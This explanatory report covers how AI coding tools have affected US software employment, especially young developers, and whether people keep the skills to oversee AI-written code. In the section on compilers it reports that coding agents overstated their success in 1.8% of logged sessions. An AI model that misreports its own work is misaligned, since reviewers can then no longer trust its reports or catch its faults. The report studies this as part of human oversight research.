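Neither of the two forecasts for AI tests this possibility. Schmidt and colleagues leave new tasks out of their model. Esposito and Zhang include new products, but assume that making them takes the same mix of people and AI as making existing ones.

Kerr also describes an incentive to automate the steps that people still do. A warehouse that needs people for one last step must keep aisles and shelves they can reach, so automating that step lets the owner redesign the whole building. In software, review is increasingly the step left to people. Checking AI-written code is new work for them, but Anthropic already uses one copy of Claude to judge whether another has succeeded.

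## What has happened to software workers since AI began writing code?

The United States has more software workers than it did when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but their number has grown much more slowly since then, and employment among developers in their early twenties has fallen. How much of this AI caused is unclear, because rising interest rates, a tax change and the end of the pandemic boom all hit software companies in the same year.

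### How far coders have fallen behind

The most careful estimate for software workers as a whole comes from Crane and Soto, whose method also revealed the hidden loss of bank tellers' jobs. O*NET, a US government database, rates the importance of programming in each occupation from 1 to 5, and Crane and Soto count everyone in an occupation rated above 2.76 as a coder. That includes programmers, software developers, web developers and database administrators, but also physicists and people who program machine tools. They chose the cutoff to exclude IT managers, who score 2.75. Coders made up 3.7% of US employment in 2022, and about a third of them worked for firms that design computer systems for other companies.

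Coders are a good group to study because there is little doubt that AI affects their work. The two best-known measures of exposure to AI differ about half the time on which occupations belong in the most exposed fifth, but both put at least 98% of coders there.

Before ChatGPT, the number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year, compared with 1.3% for all private employment. Since then it has grown by about 1% a year. Part of the slowdown could reflect slower growth in the industries that employ coders, so Crane and Soto calculate how fast coder employment would have grown if it had kept pace with other jobs in the same industries. For example, if 60% of coders work in software firms, where the number of other staff grows by 4%, and 40% work in banks, where it grows by 1%, coder employment would need to grow by 2.8% to keep pace (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1). If it grows by only 1%, the remaining 1.8 points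 of the gap are due to something specific to coders.

Against this benchmark, coders' growth fell by 3.2 points a year after ChatGPT, compared with 3.9 points without the correction. Slower industry growth therefore explains less than a fifth of the slowdown overall, but about two-fifths in industries where coders are over a tenth of the staff. Crane and Soto repeated the calculation for the occupations least exposed to AI and found no clear change in most versions, which suggests that the method isn't just picking up the general upheaval after the pandemic.

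However, the correction assumes that a boom or slump changes all of an industry's jobs by the same proportion. If a company hired too many developers in 2021 but the right number of accountants, it would later cut back only on developers, and the calculation would count this as a shock to coders. Coders had also been falling behind the benchmark by about 1 point a year before ChatGPT, so the 3.2 points are a worsening of an existing trend.

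### The 500,000 missing jobs

Crane and Soto estimate the shortfall at about 500,000 jobs. There were about 5.8 million coders in November 2022, and lowering growth by 3% a year for three years leaves 5.8 × 0.97³, or 5.3 million.

The 500,000 missing jobs are mostly ones that employers never created, rather than jobs that AI eliminated, because coder employment rose over those years. Many of the people who would have filled them probably found other work, perhaps in management or other occupations that now involve some coding. The calculation also leaves out any jobs that AI created elsewhere by making the economy more productive. It can't show that AI was already saving labour, because a firm that expects AI to replace some of its developers next year may stop hiring them now.

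Crane and Soto get a similar number, about 475,000 jobs, when they apply the early results on young workers by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen to the whole economy. The match doesn't confirm either number, because they describe groups that overlap only slightly. The 475,000 covers 22-to-25-year-olds in all exposed occupations, including customer service, while the 500,000 covers coders of every age.

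The estimate also depends heavily on who counts as a coder. The table shows how much coders' yearly growth changed after ChatGPT, in percentage points, relative to the industry benchmark. The last column leaves out 2022 and 2023 because nobody knows exactly when AI began to matter.

| Definition of coder | All years | Without 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main definition | −3.2 | −4.4 |
| About 25% fewer people | −2.8 | −1.3 |
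| About half as many people | −1.2 | +1.7 |
| About 25% more people | −1.9 | −5.5 |
| About twice as many people | −1.8 | −5.1 |
| Main definition without software developers | −4.2 | −7.0 |

Crane and Soto point out that most of the estimates stay negative. They designed the main group to be large enough to measure and narrow enough to show an effect, and did not expect the result to hold under every definition. Still, the table fits poorly with the claim that AI coding tools caused the shortfall. Judging by the programming scores, the halved group consists almost entirely of programmers, software developers and network and database administrators. If the claim were right, these workers should be the most affected, but their shortfall is the smallest in the table, and it reverses when 2022 and 2023 are left out. The shortfall grows when software developers are excluded. For the halved group,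 1.2 points a year over three years is only about 110,000 missing jobs.

These results don't rule out an effect of AI on developers, because the monthly survey is small and splitting it further makes the estimates noisy. But 500,000 is a rough figure for a broad group of technical workers, so it is little evidence about developers in particular.

### Fewer developers in their early twenties

The total combines age groups that differ sharply. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, then tracks employment in each group by age.

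Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. If the exposed groups had also grown by 10%, they would have gone from 100 to 110 instead of falling to 89. The study's main figure is that 19% shortfall relative to 110. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and then 16%, but they used a different calculation that adjusted for good and bad periods at each firm. The gap was already 15% by the new measure in July 2025, and it grew by 4 percentage points over the next eleven months. The firm-adjusted estimates still point in the same direction, but they became more sensitive to technical choices after the economists improved their data.

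Software developers follow this pattern. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures every month, showed in October 2026 that employment had fallen substantially since ChatGPT's release among developers aged 22 to 25. It had fallen modestly among those somewhat older and risen in the remaining age groups.

Employers have brought this about mainly by hiring fewer young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs, and that the drop is at least as large as among young workers elsewhere. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum, who used résumés and job advertisements, also found fewer people entering junior roles. They call generative AI a "seniority-biased" technology. Raymond and Dillon's finding that firms hired fewer technical staff after adopting GitHub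 Copilot is consistent with these results.

A general hiring slowdown could produce some of this even without AI. American employers have recently hired and fired few people. An occupation that recruits university graduates gets most of its newcomers at 22 or later, so when hiring stops, its 22-to-25 age group shrinks first, whereas an occupation that recruits at 18 has already hired many of its workers in that age group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that they see a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21.

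### Interest rates, taxes and the pandemic

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Borrowing became more expensive, and software companies that depended on investors had reason to stop hiring. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two studies in which hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the rate rise but before ChatGPT. The models of 2022 were also too weak to replace many people.

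Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explain the loss of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The most exposed fifth of occupations had lost about 18% of their young workers relative to the least exposed fifth, and the figure hardly changed after controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. This test is weaker than it looks, because the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. Better evidence against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening for years, including after rates had stabilised and then fallen.

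A more serious alternative explanation for the flat headcount in software publishing is that companies overhired during the pandemic and then corrected. People moved much of their lives online in 2020, and technology companies hired more workers to meet the demand. The software publishing industry grew by more than 10% a year until late 2022 and then stopped growing. Crane and Soto find that total employment in the industries with the most coders is now about where its pre-pandemic growth would have put it.

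A simple correction of earlier gains accounts less well for the losses of young workers. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to those in the least exposed ones. They had lost all of that by November 2022, when a simple correction would have ended, but they have since lost about another 17 points.

Tax law also changed in 2022. Companies could previously deduct the whole cost of developing software, including developers' salaries, in the year they paid it. From 2022 they had to spread the deduction over several years, so a company that spent all its income on developers could owe tax despite making no profit. Crane and Soto report mixed evidence on whether this reduced research spending, and note that coders also fell behind in industries where they are a small part of the staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get nearly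 the same gap after removing technology firms or all computer occupations, so the tax change can't explain what happened to young customer service workers. The result doesn't rule out an effect on developers, because the test removes them.

Adjusting for education changes the estimates most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the 18% relative decline shrinks to 9%, and in a second sample it falls from 19% to a statistically unclear 6%. Something other than AI may have harmed young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge universities teach, in which case the comparison removes part of AI's own effect. The data can't separate these explanations because exposed occupations are mostly graduate occupations. Remote work may also have contributed to the decline, since it makes beginners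 harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that it explains little, but Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, find that it explains a good deal.

The payroll records also overrepresent large firms and include only those that stayed with ADP throughout, so they miss new companies. Between 2022 and 2024, the employment gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in these records but 2 points in a large national survey, where the margin of error included zero. A summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), traces most of the difference between the two sources to education, health care and public administration. If so, that difference matters less for software.

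Timing is the best clue to AI's share of the losses, and it makes AI a plausible cause of a good part of those since 2024 but a poor explanation for earlier ones. In a February 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, with their fullest set of corrections, the decline becomes statistically clear only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now attributes the earlier losses to other causes. In Crane and Soto's separate data, the gap between coders and their industries also opens mainly from mid-2024, although a formal test puts the break in June 2022.

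### Studies that find little effect

Most studies that find no effect look at the whole economy. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR. A large Danish study found that AI had changed how workers divided their time but not their employment, hours or earnings. In a US Census survey, only 5% of firms reported any effect on employment, and as many of them reported increases as decreases.

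These results count against a general loss of jobs, but beginners could still be unable to get hired as developers. Unemployment statistics classify people by their last job. A graduate who wanted to be a developer and now works in a café counts as employed in an occupation with little exposure to AI, and one who has never had a job isn't counted under any occupation.

By contrast, one study in SIEPR's review found that firms that adopted business AI tools increased employment by 10% over the next two years. But growing firms may be more willing to buy new software.

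Layoff announcements are poor evidence of whether AI is replacing workers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, examined several for Normal Tech. The payments company Block blamed AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation contributed. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of the about 25,000 workers dismissed across all the companies. Companies may have reasons not to report automation as a cause. Layoffs would also miss most of AI's effect on jobs if that effect comes mainly through hiring.

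Executives seem to be acting on what they expect AI to do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and 2% had made them because of AI they were already using.

### Postings and pay in 2026

Demand for developers has begun to recover. Developer job postings on Indeed fell by more than half during 2022 and 2023, then stayed mostly flat. SIEPR reports that they grew faster than postings for other occupations in the year to July 2026. However, they started from a low level and would have to more than double from there to make up the earlier fall.

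The recovery in postings also doesn't show who is getting hired. More job ads for experienced engineers would raise the number of postings even if beginners found no work, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that AI may lead employers to post jobs they have little intention of filling. New graduates in all subjects had an unemployment rate of 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. The payroll figures for October 2026 show no recovery for the youngest developers.

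Pay has moved much less than employment. Across all occupations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between more and less exposed workers of any age. Among developers, however, pay for those aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster after ChatGPT's release than pay for their older colleagues, though the difference has since narrowed. This may only be because firms hired fewer of the lowest-paid juniors, as in the bakers' example. The records also leave out bonuses and company shares, which can make up much of a senior developer's income, so seniors may have gained more than base pay shows.

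### Eight times the code, 30% more releases

Companies still employ many experienced developers even though AI writes so much code. To explain why, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI agents led developers to write eight times as much code but to publish only 30% more releases of finished software.

Both numbers come from the study of 100,000 GitHub developers by Demirer and colleagues, but they aren't directly comparable. The study estimates separate effects for three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; supervised agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work alone and return a result. A pull request, which is a proposal to add finished work to the project, usually contains several commits.

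| | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Supervised agents | +741% | +109% | +66% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +34% | +72% | not measured |
| Sum of the effects | +1,628% | +179% | +148% | +30% |

Supervised agents led to an eightfold increase in code and 20% more releases. The 30% increase in releases is the total for all the tools, which together led to about 17 times as much code. Correcting the comparison strengthens Narayanan and Kapoor's point, since even less of the extra code turned into finished software.

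Neither pair follows the same developers over time, because Demirer and colleagues added the effect for autocomplete users, who adopted their tool in 2022, to the effect for agent users, who adopted theirs in 2025. The release figures also cover only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting a tool. The effect was 29% for users of Claude Code but close to zero for users of two other agents, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's supervised agent.

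Lines of code and releases are both crude measures. AI tends to write longer code for the same job, which inflates the first column. A release that fixes one typo counts as much as one that adds ten features, so the last column may understate the gain. All of the code was also public, while most commercial software is not.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of production in stages. Each stage combines the output of the one before with human effort, such as reviewing changes or deciding what goes into a release. How much extra code helps depends on how easily it can stand in for that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.25, which means that it substitutes poorly. If the human effort at a stage stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of code can raise that stage's output only by a factor of

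(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where θ is the percentage by which the stage's output initially rises when it receives 1% more code. With θ at 0.5 and σ at 0.25, the factor is 1.26. Infinite code would then produce 26% more at the next stage, and less still at the one after. Engineers can loosen this limit by spending less time writing and more time reviewing, which the formula doesn't allow for. It also stops applying if AI takes over the review.

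### Will deciding and delivering remain human work?

Narayanan and Kapoor generalise from such results, describing software work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has shrunk the middle layer. In the outer layers, the team has to understand the code, the business and the users deeply, and take responsibility for the result. They argue that a better coding model changes little because execution never took most of the time. They cite a 2019 review in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study.

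That range is too wide to settle the matter. If all other work took as long as before, instant coding would raise a developer's output by 10% at the low end and 156% at the high end.

They also see the falling number of people with the job title "programmer" as an earlier stage of the same squeeze, but official counts of that title are too unreliable to show how tasks shifted.

One objection is that newer models do more than execute. Agents can now plan a change, run the tests, correct their own mistakes and submit the result for approval, and Anthropic already has one copy of Claude judge another's work. Demirer and colleagues' figures partly support this objection. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, so they seem to help most at a later stage than earlier tools did. In the model, a tool used closer to release has fewer human stages left after it, so a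 modest gain there can be worth more than a huge gain in writing code.

Better models also changed the results quickly. Among the first developers to adopt Claude Code, the effect on commits was fairly stable for months, then jumped after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The study's data end in March 2026, and several newer generations of tools have since replaced the ones it describes. Nobody has yet shown that the newer models narrow the gap between code and releases, but a 2025 estimate is not enough to conclude that the gap is permanent.

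Narayanan and Kapoor expected this objection. One of their two answers is that once AI can make a decision, every competitor can make it equally well, so the valuable decisions move up to a level where people still have an advantage. That has often been true in programming, where compilers took over the choice of machine instructions and left people to think about larger designs. But this argument works only if there is always a higher level at which people do better, and past experience with less capable tools is not much evidence for that.

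Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that societies can require a person to be accountable for software through law, professional norms and company policy, even if the model rarely makes mistakes. This argument depends less on what AI can do. It is a good reason to expect some engineers to remain, but a weaker reason to expect as many as today, because one engineer could sign off on a system that used to have five. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on growing demand for software to make up the difference, but there is little evidence on how strongly demand responds to price.

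### Which historical pattern does this resemble?

So far, software most resembles bank telling while cash machines were spreading. Total employment is holding up but falling behind employment in the industries around it. The workers' ages look more like those of telephone operators or newspaper typesetters, whose employers largely stopped hiring young people well before the occupations disappeared. Pay has barely moved, so there is no sign yet of the split seen between accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be removing both easy and expert tasks, with opposite effects on pay, or that pay is simply slow to adjust.

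Three and a half years of data are too little to tell whether software employment is on a long plateau or starting a steep decline. The number of telephone operators nationally rose by a third during the 1920s, even as dial telephones were replacing them city by city, and an observer in 1930 could have taken that growth as proof that the jobs were safe. Employment of experienced developers will be more informative than total developer employment. If it keeps growing as the tools improve, AI is probably still leaving them valuable work. If it starts to fall while companies produce more software, telephone operators become the better comparison.

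The data also can't yet rule out that the loss of junior jobs is temporary. If employers stopped hiring beginners because they expected too much of AI, they would have to start again once the expected savings failed to appear. The gap between young workers in exposed occupations and other young workers should then narrow, but it was still widening in June 2026.

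## Who keeps the skills needed to check AI-written code?

Oversight skill is the ability to say what a system should do, judge whether its code does it, and repair the code when it doesn't. It has five parts:

- specifying what the program must do, including in unusual cases;
- reading the code to work out what it will do;
- testing, which means choosing inputs that would expose a fault and running the program on them;
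- diagnosing the cause of a wrong result;
- repairing the code without breaking anything else.

Experienced developers may lose the skills needed to check AI-written code if they don't use them, and people who learn with AI may never acquire them. Both are forms of deskilling. How much this matters depends on which of these skills require experience of writing code.

### Checking a five-line function

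Suppose a ward nurse asks an AI for a shift-planning program and says that nobody may work two shifts at once. The program includes the following Python function. It takes a person's existing shifts and a proposed new one, and returns True if the person can take the new shift.

```
def can_work(shifts, new):
    for s in shifts:
        if new.start >= s.start and new.start < s.end:
            return False
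    return True
```

The function rejects a new shift that starts during an existing one, but accepts one that starts earlier and runs into it. If somebody already works from 14:00 to 22:00, the program will also book them from 08:00 to 16:00.

A nurse who has never written code can specify the rules for scheduling shifts better than most programmers can. The nurse may know, for example, that staff need eleven hours of rest between shifts, a rule that was missing from the request and that the function doesn't enforce.

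Reading the code is harder, though an AI could explain it. The AI could accurately say that the function refuses any shift that starts during an existing one. That sounds like the rule the nurse asked for, and only a careful reader would notice the difference.

The nurse can test the code by entering some shifts, which takes no programming. The table shows four tests for someone who already works from 14:00 to 22:00.

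| New shift | Correct answer | Original function | After a first repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00–20:00 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 06:00–14:00 | allow | allow | allow |
| 08:00–16:00 | refuse | **allow** | refuse |
| 12:00–24:00 | refuse | **allow** | **allow** |

The faulty function passes the first two tests, which are the obvious ones. A nurse who drew the shifts as bars on paper and looked for every way two bars can overlap would find the other two tests. That takes systematic thinking rather than knowledge of Python, but programmers get far more practice at thinking this way. Some faults, such as exposed staff records, never show up in ordinary use.

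When someone does notice a double booking, the cause could be this function, a mistyped time, or two managers saving changes at the same moment. The nurse can report the problem, but telling these causes apart requires knowing how the parts of the program work together.

The nurse can also ask the AI for a repair. Suppose it adds a line that refuses a new shift if it ends during an existing one. The double booking disappears and the nurse is satisfied, but the program still allows a shift from noon to midnight, which begins before the existing shift and ends after it. The correct rule is that two shifts overlap if each starts before the other ends:

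`if new.start < s.end and s.start < new.end:`

So someone who has never written code could do most of the specifying and some of the testing, but very little of the rest without relying on the AI. Current models would usually get a function this small right, but the same difficulties arise in large programs, where the rules are less clear and a fault may involve several files.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, similarly consider debugging, reading code and understanding the concepts behind it important for overseeing AI, and expect remembering exact syntax to matter less. Developers who use AI heavily also say they need more than skill at prompting. Kam, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed*, worked with 21 such experts, who described 75 tasks they do with AI and four areas of skill they rely on, including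 core software engineering. But these developers were already experienced, so they may partly have described the skills they already had.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can weaken the people who are supposed to supervise it. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators monitored automatic controls. Designers automate whatever they can because they consider people unreliable, which leaves operators with the tasks nobody knows how to automate, above all watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

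Bainbridge saw several problems with this arrangement. Operators have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than in normal running. But skills fade without practice, and an expert who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. People also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which operators rarely do when they are only watching. An operator who suddenly has to take over must first work out the plant's current state, which someone already running it would know. Watching is difficult too, because people can't stay attentive for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens.

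She warned that the automated plants of her time depended on former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have their skills. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, might therefore need the most investment in training.

Code review is easier than running a plant in one respect, because a reviewer can usually take a day to run a change repeatedly and ask questions about it. During an outage, however, a developer is under much the same time pressure as Bainbridge's operator. Code review is harder in another respect, because a plant has gauges and alarms, whereas nothing in the rota program shows that the overlap rule is wrong.

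If Bainbridge was right, experienced people should do worse without automation after they have worked with it for some time. Studies of pilots and doctors have looked for this.

### Airline pilots and endoscopists

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had sixteen airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied the level of automation and graded the pilots' performance.

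The pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand were mostly intact, even though they said they rarely practised them. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

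Overseeing code is almost entirely a thinking task, so this result is more worrying for software than a loss of hand-flying skill would have been. A developer who returns to writing code after a year might soon remember the syntax but struggle to keep track of how a large system works. However, the study is small. It also didn't test the same pilots before they began using automation, so the thinking tasks may have been harder for everyone.

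The study of endoscopists did compare periods before and after automation. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured how well doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

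*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after, 1,443 in total. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% range 1.6 to 10.5).

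The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so the fall in detection could also reflect the season, different patients or some other change at the centres. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell by very different amounts across the four centres, but it fell at all of them, which makes a purely local cause less likely. The doctors found a similar number of cancers in both periods, 6 and then 8, but these numbers are too small to show much.

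The doctors may have begun to search less actively because they were used to the software marking suspicious spots, since three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. According to HMP Global Learning Network, Budzyń and colleagues conclude that AI may have had a negative effect on endoscopists' "behaviour". If the doctors' behaviour changed, that might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians, so medicine provides only limited support for Bainbridge's prediction.

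### Experiments with developers

Studies of programmers provide stronger evidence because researchers can choose at random who gets AI. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 Python programmers to learn Trio, a collection of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience, but none had used Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant for help in a chat window, and the others had only instructions and web search. Everyone had 35 minutes to write two small programs, then took a quiz without AI.

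The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the total (Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%). The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors while working and had to solve them alone, compared with one error for the typical participant in the AI group. The AI group was not clearly faster on average, although all its members finished both programs and four of the 26 people without AI did not.

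Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and debug their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
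| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better at learning to begin with. Still, the last row shows that at least two people let an AI write their code and understood it well afterwards.

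The experiment measured whether people learned a new skill in an hour, so it doesn't show that they lose skills they already have. Participants were told to work fast and didn't need Trio afterward. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require even less involvement from the user.

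The closest later test, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), did use an agent. In it, 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave general examples of at most five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

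All the students then added features to their games using the restricted chatbot. Those who had worked with the agent did about as well as the others. Balepur and colleagues conclude that the agent group's better starting code made up for their weaker understanding of it.

Some of the questions make the problem for oversight look worse than it is. For example, students had to remember which functions their program contained, which a reviewer could look up. The agent group also did worse when asked what a piece of code was for. But they did no worse when asked how the website would change if someone altered a given piece of code, which is probably the question most like reviewing a proposed change.

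The finished games were also a poor guide to which students understood their code. Students who already knew more about web programming understood their code better in both groups, but with the agent their games were no better than those of weaker students. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) found the same mismatch in *Beyond the Prompt*, in two of ten experienced developers who used an agent on unfamiliar code. One passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, and the other passed few but explained it well. An employer therefore can't judge developers' oversight skill from whether their AI-assisted code works.

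### How developers supervise agents at work

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) shows more of what developers do outside an experiment. It collects almost 18,000 real sessions with coding agents, up to September 2026, from more than 700 public software projects. The developers had chosen to log and publish their work. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that developers committed to the project. Baumann and colleagues call this vibe coding, and its share rose from under 20% of sessions in February to over half in recent months.

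| | Person wrote all the code | Both wrote code | Agent wrote nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25% | 34% | 41% |
| Share of the agent's code that people committed | – | 56% | 65% |
| Security flaws added per 1,000 lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Most of these developers actively supervise the agent. In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, they interrupted the agent or objected to its work on half of all turns, while the agent stopped to ask them a question on only about 3%. About 15% of the interruptions came just after the agent had finished a plan, before there was any code to read.

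People can object to an agent's work without reading its code. A developer who reports that a button still doesn't work may only have looked at the screen. When vibe coding, people objected about as often as in other sessions, but the code they saved had nearly four times as many security flaws as code people wrote themselves. One explanation is that they caught only the faults they could see without reading the code.

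The comparison of security flaws is too weak to establish this. An automatic scanner counted the flaws by looking for known patterns, and people may use vibe coding for different kinds of projects. The rate for all code is 0.13, which is so close to the rate for human-written code that vibe coding can have contributed at most about 6% of the lines. The fourfold difference may therefore rest on a small number of flaws. In an earlier release of the data, which Normal Tech cites, the difference was ninefold.

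The share of agents' code that people kept rose from 44% to 59% between the two releases. Better agents or less careful reviewers could explain the increase. SWE-chat doesn't record how long people spent reading the code, so its data can't separate the two explanations. It also leaves out private company code and sessions whose results the developer threw away.

Companies may not notice if their reviewers get worse. At Google, the median code review takes five minutes. Ciera Jaspan told Verdecchia and Bogner that this number alone doesn't show whether reviews are good or bad, and that her team has failed to find a useful automatic measure of code quality.

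For now, agents make enough mistakes to keep their supervisors busy. Normal Tech quotes the developer Simon Willison as saying that supervising agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11am. Bainbridge's problem of attention would get worse as agents improve. Suppose a reviewer checks 40 changes a day. If the share with faults fell from half to one in a hundred, the reviewer would go from seeing 20 faulty changes a day to seeing two a week, and would have less practice at finding faults and much less reason to look closely. The software would be far better, but the reviewer would be less prepared for the remaining faults, which would probably also be harder to find.

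### Could source code become like machine code?

Perhaps developers won't need to read source code. Few of them can read machine code, and this rarely causes trouble because compilers reliably translate source code into it. If AI becomes equally reliable at turning requests into source code, people could check the request and the finished program without reading the source code.

In *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact*, Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg (2026) develop this idea into a deliberately extreme scenario in which a "software engine" made of AI agents produces and updates programs directly from people's requirements. Engineers maintain the engine's instructions and no longer work on the programs, so they understand source code about as little as most developers understand machine code today.

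Frattini and colleagues presented the scenario to four industry managers, three of whom found it completely plausible. One said the engine "should be as reliable as a compiler is". The fourth was sceptical because engineers know things they can't put into words, and so couldn't write into the engine's instructions. Three of the four had jobs focused on AI, and "plausible" meant only that the scenario might happen. Frattini and colleagues expect safety-critical systems to follow later, if at all.

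A programming language defines what a correct translation is, which gives compilers an advantage that no AI model can gain just by making fewer mistakes. In the rota function, `new.start >= s.start` has one meaning, so anybody could prove a compiler wrong if it left out the case in which both shifts start at the same time. The instruction "Nobody may work two shifts at once" doesn't settle whether a nurse on call at home is working, or whether two shifts may overlap by ten minutes for a handover. An AI given that instruction has to ask or choose, and there is no definition to check its choice against.

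This also makes an AI's mistakes harder to find automatically than a compiler's. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown faults in C compilers. They generated random programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. The compilers should have agreed, so any difference revealed a fault. If two AI models write rota programs from the same request, the programs may differ and both be acceptable, or both may be wrong in the same way.

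An AI agent can also do poor work and report that it succeeded. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of SWE-chat by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents overstated their success in 1.8% of sessions. At that rate, a developer with 20 sessions a week would have one such session about every three weeks. A compiler can also produce wrong code without warning, but it doesn't write a report of its work that could mislead the person checking it.

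Supporters of the compiler argument could reply that the same is true of people. A hospital that orders a rota program from a contractor can't read the code either, and the contractor may misunderstand the order or hide poor work. Hospitals manage this by testing the program, holding the contractor liable and hiring another expert when they have doubts. This is a good reply to the claim that everyone who orders software must be able to read it, but it relies on there being other experts to hire. Even machine code has some readers, such as security researchers and compiler writers. The compiler argument therefore supports a future in which far fewer people read source code, but not one in which nobody can.

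### Proofs and AI reviewers

Formal proof could give AI-written code some of a compiler's advantages. A developer states in mathematical language what a program must do, and a person or an AI writes a proof that the code does it. A small, well-tested program then checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the code or the proof. For the rota function, the developer could state that it returns True exactly when no moment falls within both the new shift and an existing one. Neither the faulty function nor its first repair could be proved correct, because a proof must cover every possible pair of shifts rather than a few examples.

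People still have to check the statement being proved. If it said only that a new shift must not start during an existing one, the faulty function would have a valid proof even though it doesn't ensure eleven hours of rest. Formal proof therefore replaces much of the reading, testing and diagnosing with writing precise specifications. That could be worthwhile when the statement is much shorter than the code, as with sorting a list or encrypting a message. It helps less when people can't say exactly what they want, as with a rota that staff will consider fair.

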